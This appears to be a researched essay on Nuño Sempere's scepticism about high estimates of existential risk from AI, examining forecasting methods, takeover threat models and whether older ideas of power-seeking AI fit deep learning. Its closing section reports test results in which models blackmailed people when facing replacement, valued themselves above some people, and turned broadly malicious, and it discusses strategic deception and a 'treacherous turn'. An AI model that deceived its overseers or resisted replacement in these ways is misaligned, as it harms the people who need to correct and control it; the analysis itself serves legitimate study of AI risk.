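# Nuño Sempere's 2023 essay on scepticism about high estimates of existential risk from AI

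## What the essay claims and what it leaves open

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who study the subject often estimate the probability of such a catastrophe, sometimes by a stated date, and call this a doom estimate or p(doom). In early 2023 these estimates ranged from a few per cent to more than 90%. On 23 January 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere published *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, an essay arguing against the highest of these estimates. It appeared on his blog and on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

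Sempere was then doing research with the support of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which works on methods of estimation. He also belonged to the forecasting group Samotsvety. In *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, Samotsvety (2022) named him as one of the three people who mainly started the group. This background gives his judgement some weight, but only limited weight on the essay's subject, which is risk over the decades up to 2070. Samotsvety (2023) warned in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* that the group's track record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year.

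Sempere thinks that probabilities of 70 or 80% and above for an AI catastrophe within our lifetimes are "probably just incorrect". His standard example of a high estimate is an 80% risk by 2070 from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. He recalls meeting someone at an effective altruism social event who put the chance of doom by 2070 at 96% and was badly calibrated on a practice tool. (A well-calibrated person's 90% predictions come true about nine times in ten.) One anonymous acquaintance is weak evidence that such estimates are common, and a commenter on the EA Forum replied that most people working on AI safety put the risk well below 80%. But at least one forecaster in the group Samotsvety had given a similarly high estimate, a 91.5% chance of an AI takeover by 2100.

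Sempere gives three reasons to distrust arguments for very high risk. First, the arguments rely on long chains of inference and on concepts too vague to support the conclusion. Second, a selection effect unrelated to truth shapes which arguments people encounter, because a small, clever community has spent years building the case for danger and no community has put the same effort into the case against. Third, he distrusts the social dynamics of the groups where he first encountered these ideas. These are reasons to give the existing arguments less weight, and so to lower an estimate of 80%, but they don't determine how far to lower it, and they are not arguments that AI is safe.

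### The 10% and the 40%

Sempere puts the probability of doom at about 10%. He gives about a 40% chance that by 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build advanced power-seeking AI. Roughly, these are systems that outperform the best people at important tasks and can make and carry out plans in the world, including plans to gain power.

Put together, the two figures imply a third, which Sempere does not work out:

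P(doom, given such AI) = 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25

The division is valid only if all the risk comes from such systems. If two of the ten percentage points came from elsewhere, such as weaker AI used by a terrorist group, the answer would be 0.08 / 0.40, or 20%. The 10% must also refer to 2070, like the 40%, though he gives no date for it.

A one-in-four chance of catastrophe is hardly scepticism in the everyday sense. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had put the total risk at roughly 5% by 2070 in a 2021 report, according to the summary *Power Seeking AI and Existential Risk*. Carlsmith gave 65% to the feasibility question, which makes his conditional figure about 8%. So Sempere was less confident than Carlsmith that the technology would arrive, and about three times as worried about what would follow if it did. (Carlsmith later raised his total above 10%, which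 narrows the gap.)

The same arithmetic shows that much of the disagreement with people who put the risk at 80% is about dates. If the systems have only a 40% chance of becoming feasible by 2070, the risk by then is at most 40%, even if disaster is certain once they exist. To reach 80%, a person has to be nearly sure of both steps, for instance 90% that the systems arrive and 89% that catastrophe follows. In the longest reply on the EA Forum, a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers hold some of the highest doom estimates, partly concedes this. They found the case for extreme risk very strong but the timing far more uncertain. They also thought the timing mattered less, since the end of humanity would be just as tragic if it came a few years after one's own death.

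Sempere's 40% is surprisingly low compared with the forecasts of his own group, Samotsvety, which met on 21 January 2023, two days before the essay came out, to discuss when AGI would arrive. The group's average forecast was 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, and the lowest of the eight individual forecasts for 2050 was 44%. Matthew van der Merwe and Pablo Stafforini, in issue 7 of their newsletter *Future Matters*, listed Sempere as one of the three people who shared the update. Different definitions explain part of the gap. The group asked when a machine could pass a hard version of the Turing test, in which judges do their best to unmask it, and a machine might do that without being able to plan a bid for power. But the difference in definition would have to matter a great deal to explain the whole gap, because Sempere's estimate covers twenty more years than the group's 2050 forecasts.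 Either he was not among the eight forecasters, or he thought a machine that could pass the test would still be far from able to plan that well.

### Where 10% stood, and where it stands now

Ten per cent was a middling estimate at the time. In early 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson estimated 2%, the philosopher William MacAskill 3% and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano 10 to 20%, while MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, appeared to be above 90%. A staff member of the careers charity 80,000 Hours told Sempere that their own estimate was near 5% and doubted that the essay was very relevant to people whose estimates were already that low.

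The eleven Samotsvety members who gave forecasts in September 2022 differed widely. To combine their forecasts, the group dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. (For example, forecasts of 10% and 50% have odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, whose geometric mean is 1 to 3, or 25%.) The table compares the results with Sempere's figure and a recent one.

| Who, and when | What the forecast is about | Probability |
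|---|---|---|
| Sempere, January 2023 | Doom from AI | About 10% |
| Samotsvety, September 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% (individuals: 3 to 91.5%) |
| Samotsvety, September 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% (individuals: 4 to 98%) |
| Median AI expert, mid-2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100, after slow AI progress | 2% |
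| Median AI expert, mid-2026 | The same, after rapid AI progress | 10% |

Samotsvety also published figures for the five members who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism before joining. These were lower, 14% for takeover and 23% for catastrophe given AGI. Sempere's implied 25% is close to the second figure, although the two are based on different definitions of the technology. Five people are too few to prove that the movement's culture pushes estimates up, but the difference is in the direction he would predict.

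The 2026 rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its question differs from one about existential risk because it counts a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity even if civilisation recovers, but not a permanent loss of human control that kills no one. With that caveat, the median expert estimate assuming rapid progress matches Sempere's number and is far below 80%.

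### What he does not say

Sempere writes that existential risk from AGI is still important, but he objects to people who treat it as all but assured. When he posted the essay to The Motte, a debating forum, as *Skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, he invited readers to tell him that he was the crazy one. In his summary there, he wrote that the specifics of how the danger would develop were "still up in the air".

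Sempere also leaves open whether AI doom is conjunctive, requiring several things all to hold, or disjunctive, requiring only one of several. Each added condition makes doom less likely in the first case, while each added route makes it more likely in the second. He leans towards seeing doom as more conjunctive than disjunctive, but says the matter is unclear to him and suggests splitting one's probability between the two readings.

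Sempere does not accuse the pessimists of lying. The MIRI staff member took him to mean that they either avoid the arguments against doom or withhold them. Sempere answered that he needed no conspiracy, conscious or otherwise, just as one needs no conspiracy to explain why there are so many medieval proofs of God. He accepted that people who report high estimates sincerely believe them. But the essay also quotes a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran reasoning workshops, who alleged a "usually consciously" hidden effort there to make participants afraid of AI. Years later, in a comment on the EA Forum, Sempere said he thought this source was talking about people deceiving themselves. Another user pointed back to the word "consciously", and the plain wording supports that user's reading. Still, the allegation concerns one organisation, and Sempere was quoting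 it rather than making it himself.

The essay's largest gap is that Sempere does not show how he reached his 10%. He distinguishes the probability that an argument or model gives from an all-things-considered probability, which is what a person believes after allowing for the chance that the argument or model is wrong. His 10% is presumably the second kind. He ends by proposing several decompositions for Samotsvety to use, which split a forecast into steps, give each step a probability and combine them, but he fills in no numbers. One starts by asking whether AGI will be a big deal, then whether it will lead to problems if so, and then whether those problems will be existential. A reader who had given him feedback on an earlier version said the essay was more a case that extreme views seem "fishy" than a model of what AI will do and why.

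This leaves him open to challenge from people with lower estimates as well as higher ones. Another commenter asked why people settle on 5% rather than 0.1%, and suspected that 5% often means "can't rule it out". Sempere's three grounds for distrust don't justify choosing 5% over 0.1%, because someone with the lower estimate could cite all three.

### Weaknesses he admits, and what he would do differently

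Sempere lists the essay's faults near its start. He says that putting an unease into words can turn into rationalising it, and that some of his points are disputed and others "dead obvious", though readers disagree about which are which. He is also reacting to a worldview he had only partly digested, which he met between 2016 and 2019 around MIRI, CFAR, a summer camp for teenagers called ESPR and the discussion site LessWrong. He says that perhaps nobody holds this worldview now, and that to a large extent he is arguing with his past self. This last admission limits the essay most, because anyone who learned the case for AI risk elsewhere or later has to check whether each criticism applies to the version they believe.

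At the end, Sempere also worries that he may have made himself unable to learn from his opponents. If the arguments that reach him are a filtered sample, another good argument for doom should barely change his view, whether or not it is right. He suggests he could still learn by seeing whose predictions about AI come true, experimenting with the latest models himself, and deferring to people he trusts on independent grounds. In the comments, he adds that strong evidence, such as an experimental result or a mathematical proof, would still change his mind, but that weak or fuzzy arguments would sway him much less.

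Sempere is slightly more concerned than before about unknown dangers and risks other than AI, and more favourable to measures, such as bunkers, that make civilisation robust against many kinds of disaster. He does not think AGI soon is particularly likely, and he would rather aim to safeguard humanity through the 21st century than fixate on AI. He says the difference does not matter all that much in practice.

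Sempere may understate how much the difference between high and low estimates of AI risk matters. A bunker that protects people from pandemics and nuclear war but not from a hostile superintelligence can help only in futures that AI does not end. Someone who puts the chance of AI doom at 80% gives those futures a 20% chance, while someone who puts it at 10% gives them 90%, so on these crude assumptions the bunker is worth four and a half times as much to the second person. One commenter made a similar point without the numbers, that going from 90% to 10% could matter more than Sempere supposed. His claim is easier to defend if he means only that AI remains a leading priority at 10%.

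### Later statements

His later work follows the broader aim. By 2025 his team at the organisation Sentinel was publishing a weekly brief on global risks, and Sempere posted summaries of it on the EA Forum. One issue covered the odds of a ceasefire in Ukraine, the spread of the chikungunya virus and Meta's rules for its chatbots. He also continued his earlier argument. In response to the suggestion that people with very low doom estimates do not understand the problem of aligning AI with human aims, he said that they might "disagree with the frame". He also observed that people with a special interest in existential risk are more likely to take part in forecasts of it.

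Two posts on Bluesky go beyond the essay. In September 2025, after a conversation about humanity losing control to AI, Sempere (2025) wrote that Paraguay does not rule the world and yet does fine. Sempere was now questioning whether losing control would be a catastrophe at all, and not just how likely a catastrophe was, as in the essay. The comparison is weak as it stands, because Paraguay's powerful neighbours are people with much the same needs as Paraguayans, and the dispute is about whether AI systems would be tolerable neighbours.

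On 17 November 2025 Sempere wrote, without naming anyone, that some people badly want particular AI threat models (accounts of how the harm would come about) to be right and so "kind of bend evidence to fit their notions". This is a harsher charge than the one he made in 2023, when he held that the arguments could end up one-sided without any fault in the people who made them. Neither post includes a new probability.

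## Whether catastrophe needs many steps or only one

Sempere noticed that forecasts which split AI risk into a few steps, such as Joe Carlsmith's, tend to come out lower than other forecasts. Either the method pushes the answer down, or an AI catastrophe needs several things to go wrong in turn. The method alone can't settle the matter, since two reviewers of Carlsmith's work who both reasoned in steps reached estimates of 3.5% and more than 77%.

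### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out six premises about the years up to 2070. He gave each one a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the six gives the probability that they all hold.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
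| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
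| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total most. One concerns the difficulty of building safe systems. Carlsmith thought that developers might only need systems that behave well in the situations those systems actually encounter, and that ordinary testing would expose many dangerous ones before release unless they hid their aims. The other concerns the growth of the damage. He pointed out that $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the end of human control, but he also thought that a world that had suffered that much damage would be in serious trouble.

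Carlsmith held all these numbers loosely. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and low and high values for the premises gave him totals from about 1% to about 40%. Modest changes are enough to produce his revised May 2022 figure of more than 10%. If each 65% becomes 75%, the 80% becomes 92% and each 40% becomes 46%, the total is 10.4%, and hardly anyone could justify choosing 40% over 46% on questions like these.

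Some of the premises also depend on a shared assumption, instrumental convergence, which is the thesis that power helps with almost any goal and that capable agents will therefore tend to pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examined the leading defences of this thesis and argued that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI systems will seek power. A reader's probabilities for the premises about safe design, damage and loss of power should therefore rise or fall together, depending on whether the reader is sure of the thesis or persuaded by Thorstad.

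### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had objected to forecasts of this kind five years before Carlsmith's report. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six hurdles, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

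Yudkowsky blamed three errors. First, people don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine the earlier steps coming true. Anyone who had watched Trump clear four hurdles would have learned that they had misjudged the voters, and would have raised his chances at the fifth. Second, people overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they avoid giving probabilities near 100%, so a sceptic can lower almost any overall probability by adding steps. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, but if the right figure for each was 95%, the answer should be 60%.

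Carlsmith discussed these problems. As a partial check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this is weak evidence, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also said that his figure is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since such a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. But he added that an argument with very few premises can hide necessary steps.

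Some people also objected to the word "fallacy". Yudkowsky had singled out Jeff Kaufman's many-step estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended his estimate, in which the probabilities were already conditional. Commenters complained that the label let critics dismiss a forecast without finding a mistake in it. One of them relayed the recollection of a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, that its top forecasters made many-step estimates all the time.

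So the multiplication is sound, but people can go wrong in the probabilities they choose, and a chain of steps can produce a high estimate if those probabilities are high. The reviews of Carlsmith's draft, which he gathered in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, include both low and high estimates. The philosopher Christian Tarsney used all six premises and got 3.5%. Nate Soares of MIRI used a shorter chain, with 85% for the arrival of the technology, 95% for the difficulty of alignment and 95% for catastrophe after that, which gives 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number much too low.

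The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2022), thought Carlsmith's premises encouraged readers to ask how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, when they should ask how it could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He suspected that this framing lowered people's estimates of the risk, and noted that Soares had a similar concern.

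### Soares's reversal

In July 2022, Soares argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* that humanity's survival depends on many conditions, and that a failure at almost any point can be fatal. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. For humanity to survive, he wrote, there has to be some way of using early AGI to stop anyone from destroying the world, and a leading organisation has to know of it, accept it and have time to carry it out. Governments must not get in the way, and researchers must see every lethal problem coming early enough to solve it. The organisation must also be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under heavy pressure, and must keep its technology from leaking.

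Any such list can also be read as a list of ways to get the opposite outcome. If doom needs six things to happen, survival needs only one of them not to happen, and the reverse holds for Soares's list. The estimate depends on which outcome requires every condition to hold, and on how closely the conditions are correlated. Take six conditions with a 70% chance each. If they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.7^6, or about 12%. If they are perfectly correlated, they hold or fail together, so the chance is 70%. For a case in between, suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and each condition independently has a 95% chance if it is competent and a 45% chance if it is not. The average for each condition is still 70%, but the chance that all six hold is about 37%.

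| Probability of doom if | Independent | In between | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom needs all six conditions | 12% | 37% | 70% |
| Survival needs all six conditions | 88% | 63% | 30% |

If the conditions are independent, the probability of doom is 12% when survival is the default and doom requires every condition to hold, and 88% when doom is the default and survival requires every condition to hold. If the conditions are perfectly correlated, the order reverses, and doom is more likely when survival is the default.

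Soares expected the charge that he was committing the multiple-stage fallacy in the other direction, and he conceded that his conditions are correlated. Some can also substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team. He thought the conditions were correlated mainly through humanity's general competence. He accepted that adding more problems to the list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. Someone who gives a 20% chance that people will prove able to handle everything on the list can't put the chance of ruin above 80%.

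Given this concession, the argument depends less on the length of the list than it appears to. It depends mostly on the judgement that governments and laboratories will handle AGI about as badly as the US government handled COVID. Soares himself says that the only thing he knows of that would overturn his case is a rapid improvement in how competently humanity handles AGI.

A commenter called titotal pointed out that Soares's list assumes an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity, which Carlsmith treated as a separate question and put at 40%. A reader who gives humanity a 90% chance of failing Soares's list, but accepts Carlsmith's 40% for what follows, would put the chance of AI defeating humanity at 36%. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that overtook about 2,500 years of human thought about the board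 game Go after some 72 hours of playing against itself. He granted that this doesn't prove the same about science, where progress depends on physical data, but called it a strong hint.

### Sempere's answer, and Bensinger's

Sempere felt some social pressure to accept that Soares had shown Carlsmith's method to be biased, but he divided his credence between that and the possibility that catastrophe really does require several things to happen. In support of the second possibility, he pointed out that AI causing a large catastrophe and then going on to cause human extinction seem to be separate steps, which a forecaster should model separately.

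Splitting credence is sensible, but it can give a sceptic an uncomfortably high estimate. An even split between Carlsmith's original 5% and Soares's 90% gives 47.5%. Reaching Sempere's 10% requires giving Soares's picture a weight of only about 6%. Sempere can avoid this problem if he thinks a biased method calls for a modest correction, say from 5% to 15%, rather than a jump to 90%. He doesn't say how large he thinks the bias is.

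In the EA Forum comments, Sempere added that he had reread Soares's post and found a good statement of what Soares thinks needs to happen, but no case for it. He wanted mechanisms and counter-considerations. For example, on the risk that governments would blunder, he thought the relevant body was the US Department of Defense, which seemed to him much more competent than the agencies that dealt with COVID. The complaint is fair, but Soares called his list a toy model meant to give some flavour of his view, and Bensinger had told readers in 2022 that its purpose was to explain to puzzled people why MIRI staff regard the risk as disjunctive. The post does little to refute Carlsmith, and Sempere was right not to treat it as a refutation.

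Bensinger, who wrote the longest reply to the essay, suspected that the people around Sempere were conflating four claims. He accepted two. He finds Soares's arguments for disjunctiveness compelling, and so has a relatively high doom estimate. He also thinks Soares and Yudkowsky have discredited the idea that reasoning in stages is generally reliable when there are no strong prior grounds for thinking the outcome conjunctive or unlikely. He rejected the claims that Soares's argument is so airtight that no reasonable person could disagree, and that people may assume AI risk is disjunctive without looking at the problem. Bensinger wrote that Sempere deserved credit for resisting if anyone was pressing him to believe either of those.

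The two men therefore agree more on method than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both think people have to argue for the structure of the problem. They differ on what to distrust when nobody has done so. The Good Judgment forecasters' record slightly favours Sempere on this point, though it comes from far more ordinary questions.

Disjunctive arguments have a matching weakness. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, the forum user TFD observed that listing many routes and slightly overestimating the probability of each inflates the total. Ten mutually exclusive routes at 2% each add up to 20%, but someone who puts each at 5% gets 50%. TFD noted that people seldom show this sum and instead say that the case for doom is disjunctive, which hides the overestimate.

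### Counting the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) try to make the sceptic list the ways humanity could survive, and they describe four. Scientific barriers may keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If neither happens, the systems' goals may keep them from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable any that would.

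Humanity perishes only if all four layers fail, so the probability of doom is the product of the four chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier failures. A 50% chance of success at every layer gives a 6.25% chance of doom. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10% chance of success gets 66%, and an optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%, a 6,561-fold difference. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to the chance of survival. The three philosophers conclude that the risk is at least about 5%, because a lower figure requires great confidence. To put the risk at 5% or lower, someone who gives an 80% chance that AI never becomes powerful enough must still believe that the remaining two layers would save humanity at least three times in four.

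The paper is framed around survival, but its account of doom still requires several things all to happen, as in Carlsmith's report. The two differ in who has to defend which claims. In a published reply, Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics describes the paper's method as starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways out. The paper's results are also hard to compare with forecasts for 2070, because it considers a period of a few thousand years, which gives a ban or a safety system much longer to fail.

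In *What are the odds?*, Marco Grossi (2025) says he thinks 6.25% is too low even for someone with no information. He points out that the best tools for overseeing powerful AI would probably be other AI systems, which are no use if nobody has learned to align them. If half the possible methods of oversight depend on alignment, the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed drops from 50% to 25%, and the probability of doom rises to 9.4%. It rises to 10.4% when he also counts a ban on research as a crude form of oversight. The 6.25% estimate is another example of the first error Yudkowsky described, failing to revise the later steps after imagining that the earlier ones have happened.

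Leonard Dung of Ruhr University Bochum sees an error in the opposite direction. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, he argues that the method leaves out some ways to survive, such as a world in which many powerful AI systems hold one another in check. It therefore gives an upper bound on the risk, while arguments like Carlsmith's, which leave out some ways to perish, give a lower bound. Dung recommends using both and treating a lower bound that exceeds the upper as a sign of a mistake. By that test, Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10% by 2070 is hard to reconcile with a 50% chance for each of the four layers. Different definitions might explain the gap, since *AI Survival Stories* does not count a world as a catastrophe if AI rules but leaves people free in their personal lives.

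Cappelen and colleagues agreed with Dung in principle and were happy to add his world of many systems as a fifth story, but they doubted that they had missed much else. They compared the forecast to listing the reasons a friend might skip a party, where the list is never complete but usually includes the true reason. The analogy makes the method look more reliable than it is, because people have seen many friends skip parties and have never seen superhuman AI arrive. Grossi shows how much the unlisted stories could matter. Nobody knows how many extra layers there are, but one with a 50% chance of success halves the 6.25%, and four cut it to 0.4%.

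### How far to trust the model

Because of doubts like these, Sempere separates a model's estimate from what a person should believe all things considered. Carlsmith tried to do something similar informally, by loosely factoring into his probabilities a background sense that visions of the future as specific as his usually turn out wrong.

Sempere wanted the allowance made openly, and several of the decompositions he suggested to Samotsvety are attempts at it. One asks whether "we are right about this AGI stuff", then whether that means AGI will be dangerous, and then whether it will lead to extinction. Multiplying those three answers leaves out the worlds in which the worriers are wrong about AGI and AI destroys humanity anyway. Another of his proposals, which he calls inside the model and outside the model, repairs this. It takes the probability from a model, asks whether the model's concepts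 are robust enough to support chains of inference, and then asks what the risk is if they aren't:

P(doom) = trust × model's probability + (1 − trust) × fallback

Suppose a model's probability of doom is 60% and a forecaster has 50% confidence in the model. If the fallback, the probability of doom when the model is unsound, is 5%, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 32.5%. If the fallback is 50%, the overall probability is 55%.

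The two results bear on another of Sempere's claims, that the higher someone's estimate is, the more unknown unknowns should move it towards 50%. That is true if the fallback is 50%. If the fallback is 5%, unknown unknowns move a high estimate towards 5%, and enough of them take it below 50%. A fallback of 50% would also be awkward for Sempere, because it raises low estimates as readily as it lowers high ones. If a model gives 10% and is half trusted, the estimate becomes 30%. And 50% isn't a neutral starting point for someone who knows nothing, because it treats doom and survival as two equally likely possibilities. Someone who divided the future into extinction, a disaster that humanity recovers from, and no disaster could just as well start with a third for each.

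Sempere has a better argument for a low fallback, at least when the forecast has a date. He thinks unknown unknowns mostly delay AGI, since a pandemic or a nuclear war would disrupt the supply chains that AI depends on. Delay lowers the risk by 2070, but it does much less to lower the risk that AI eventually destroys humanity, which MIRI's staff mostly care about. Someone who regards ruin as the default will also choose a high fallback, so doubting the model changes their estimate little.

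For everyone else, a very high estimate requires a lot of confidence in the model behind it. A person whose model gives 90% and whose fallback is 5% must be 88% confident in the model to reach an overall estimate of 80%. Even with a fallback of 50%, they must be 75% confident in it. Sempere doubts that anyone can forecast well across several decades, and a reader who shares that doubt will find either level of confidence hard to justify.

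## Whether older ideas about AI fit the systems that were built

Whether a model of AI risk deserves trust depends partly on whether its concepts fit the world, and Sempere uses an example from economics to show how they can fail to. Georgists want governments to raise all their revenue by taxing the value of land, excluding buildings. They argue that this tax can't distort anyone's decisions, because nobody can make more land and nothing an owner does changes the value of the bare site. The reasoning looks sound and has persuaded many people, but someone has to measure the value of the bare site, which may reintroduce inefficiency. Sempere also cites an objection by the economist David Friedman. As Sempere understands it, the tax rewards people for the difference their own improvement makes, when it should reward their Shapley value, which is much harder to estimate.

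The Shapley value averages what a person adds across every order in which the participants could join. Suppose a café and a theatre cost 70 each to build and are worth 100 together but nothing apart. If either builder withdrew, the whole 100 would be lost, so under a scheme that pays people for the difference they make, each would receive 100. Both would then build, spending 140 on something worth 100. Under the Shapley value, each would receive 50, which is less than the 70 it costs to build, so neither would build.

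Sempere thinks problems like this are severe in forecasts ten or thirty years ahead, where concepts "shift like sand under your feet". But his land tax example supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws from it. The two objections show that a land tax is imperfect, not that it is a bad tax. A faulty concept can also lead people to miss a real danger as easily as to imagine one. Sempere has to say which concepts are faulty before his general unease can justify a lower estimate of AI risk.

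### The machines behind the early arguments

Sempere is most suspicious of the assumptions about what kind of machine AI would be. As he understands it, MIRI and others began their work in the 2000s, before deep learning dominated the field, and the arguments he absorbed seemed to be about one of two kinds of machine.

The first is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the plan with the highest score:

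score of a plan = sum, over all programs that fit the observations so far, of 2^(−program length in bits) × the reward the program predicts

No real computer could carry out this calculation. The second machine is a far stronger version of Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980. Eurisko followed rules of thumb and could rewrite them, including the rules for rewriting rules. In deep learning, by contrast, nobody writes the goals or the rules by hand. Training adjusts the numbers in a large network until its outputs match examples or earn reward.

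Sempere lists five features that a formidable Eurisko might have but that near-term systems may lack by default.

| Feature | What the older picture suggests |
|---|---|
| Alien values | The machine pursues its target without any of the concerns people grow up with |
| A maximalist desire for world domination | More control nearly always means a higher score |
| Convergence to a utility function | The machine comes to rank all outcomes on one consistent scale and acts to get the highest |
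| Very competent strategic deception | It behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong (a "treacherous turn") |
| Self-improvement | It redesigns itself, and each version is better at redesigning the next |

Sempere's list ends with "etc.", and he doesn't claim that any of the five is impossible. He thinks imagining such machines is a fruitful way to come up with things that could go wrong, but can't show that they will. Some of the old concerns carry over to deep learning, but he is unsure which ones, so he lowers his estimate by an amount he doesn't specify.

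His account of the history is roughly right. Bensinger recalled that in about 2010 MIRI wasn't confident about how people would reach AI, but expected them to need at least some new insight into how intelligence works. Its leading scenario was not that people would run a slightly altered old method on much more hardware.

### Safer than what?

Bensinger drew the opposite lesson from deep learning. He thinks it raises the probability of doom, mostly because it is an opaque and indirect way to build an intelligent system and gives developers few ways to control what forms inside. He also thinks humanity was unlucky in three ways. AI started working well early, which left less time to study alignment. This happened without much new understanding of reasoning, so people learned little from the progress about how to align AI. The methods that succeeded were also more opaque than most of the older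 ones.

Sempere agreed that progress in deep learning had raised the risk compared with no such progress, but he thought it had advantages over equal progress towards a "seed AI", a system built to improve itself in pursuit of a programmed utility function. A trained network does the kinds of things that training reinforced, which seemed safer to him than optimising a function that nobody knows how to write. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, seemed to him "wildly more safe" than a seed AI at the same level.

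Bensinger answered that this compares the wrong things, because GPT-3 is not an AGI. He would compare an AGI built by deep learning with a seed AGI, or compare GPT-3 with whatever limited systems people would have built on the way to a seed AGI. In his view, GPT-3's safety would matter a lot if something like GPT-3 could save the world, but otherwise it is weak evidence about its more powerful successors. His logic is right, but Sempere's list was about near-term systems, and GPT-3 was reasonable evidence about those.

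Bensinger reused parts of his comment, including the passages on general intelligence, AlphaGo and heart surgery, in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an April 2023 essay for MIRI. Opacity is the ninth of its ten reasons. He adds that developers can't train a system not to kill people by showing it real cases where it has killed people, so they have to work with flawed substitutes.

In his other reply to Sempere, he argued that people who find current systems unthreatening often mistake a reason to expect AGI later for a reason to expect that it will never come, as people did in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010. He wanted to see a likely path from "nearer-term systems are less scary" to "nobody builds the scary ones". He granted that extra years lower the risk, but only to the extent that people use them to solve alignment.

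This is a good objection to inferring long-run safety from GPT-3. It is weaker against an estimate of risk by a fixed date, such as 2070, because delay alone can lower that estimate. There is also at least one candidate for the path Bensinger asked for. One of Sempere's readers on The Motte, who put AI doom at about 30% by 2100, thought deep learning made it plausible that an AI would try to seize power and fail before any AI could succeed. Such a failure would make drastic controls politically possible. The reader halved their estimate when they first saw this possibility.

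### The five doubts since 2023

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have utility functions by having them choose between many pairs of outcomes and checking whether a single scale of values could account for the choices. To a considerable degree it could, and the fit improved as models got larger. Some of the values were disturbing, including cases where a model valued itself above some people. But Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the preferences models express are highly unstable across ways of presenting the question, so a consistent ranking under one format may owe a good deal to that format. AIXI is frightening because it organises its actions around the top-ranked outcome, and answering a questionnaire consistently falls far short of that. Sempere's doubt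 is weaker than it was in 2023, when little evidence of this kind existed, but the matter is unsettled.

**Alien values.** In 2025 OpenAI researchers studied models that turned broadly malicious after training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure computer code. They traced much of the change to a pattern inside the network that was also active on text about morally dubious characters. The models' values were bad but familiar, like those of a villain in the training text, which slightly favours Sempere's doubt about alien values. Bensinger's essay argues in reply that a system can predict people without being like them, just as a person can model clouds without being a cloud. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist calls AI an "alien mind". That is a description rather than a finding, and this doubt also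 remains unsettled.

Sempere's doubt about world domination has held up best. The worst behaviour that laboratories have reported from their tests tends to be local. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models from several developers worked in a fictional company, and some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or when their instructions clashed with the company's plans. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and nothing they did in it resembled a bid for world power.

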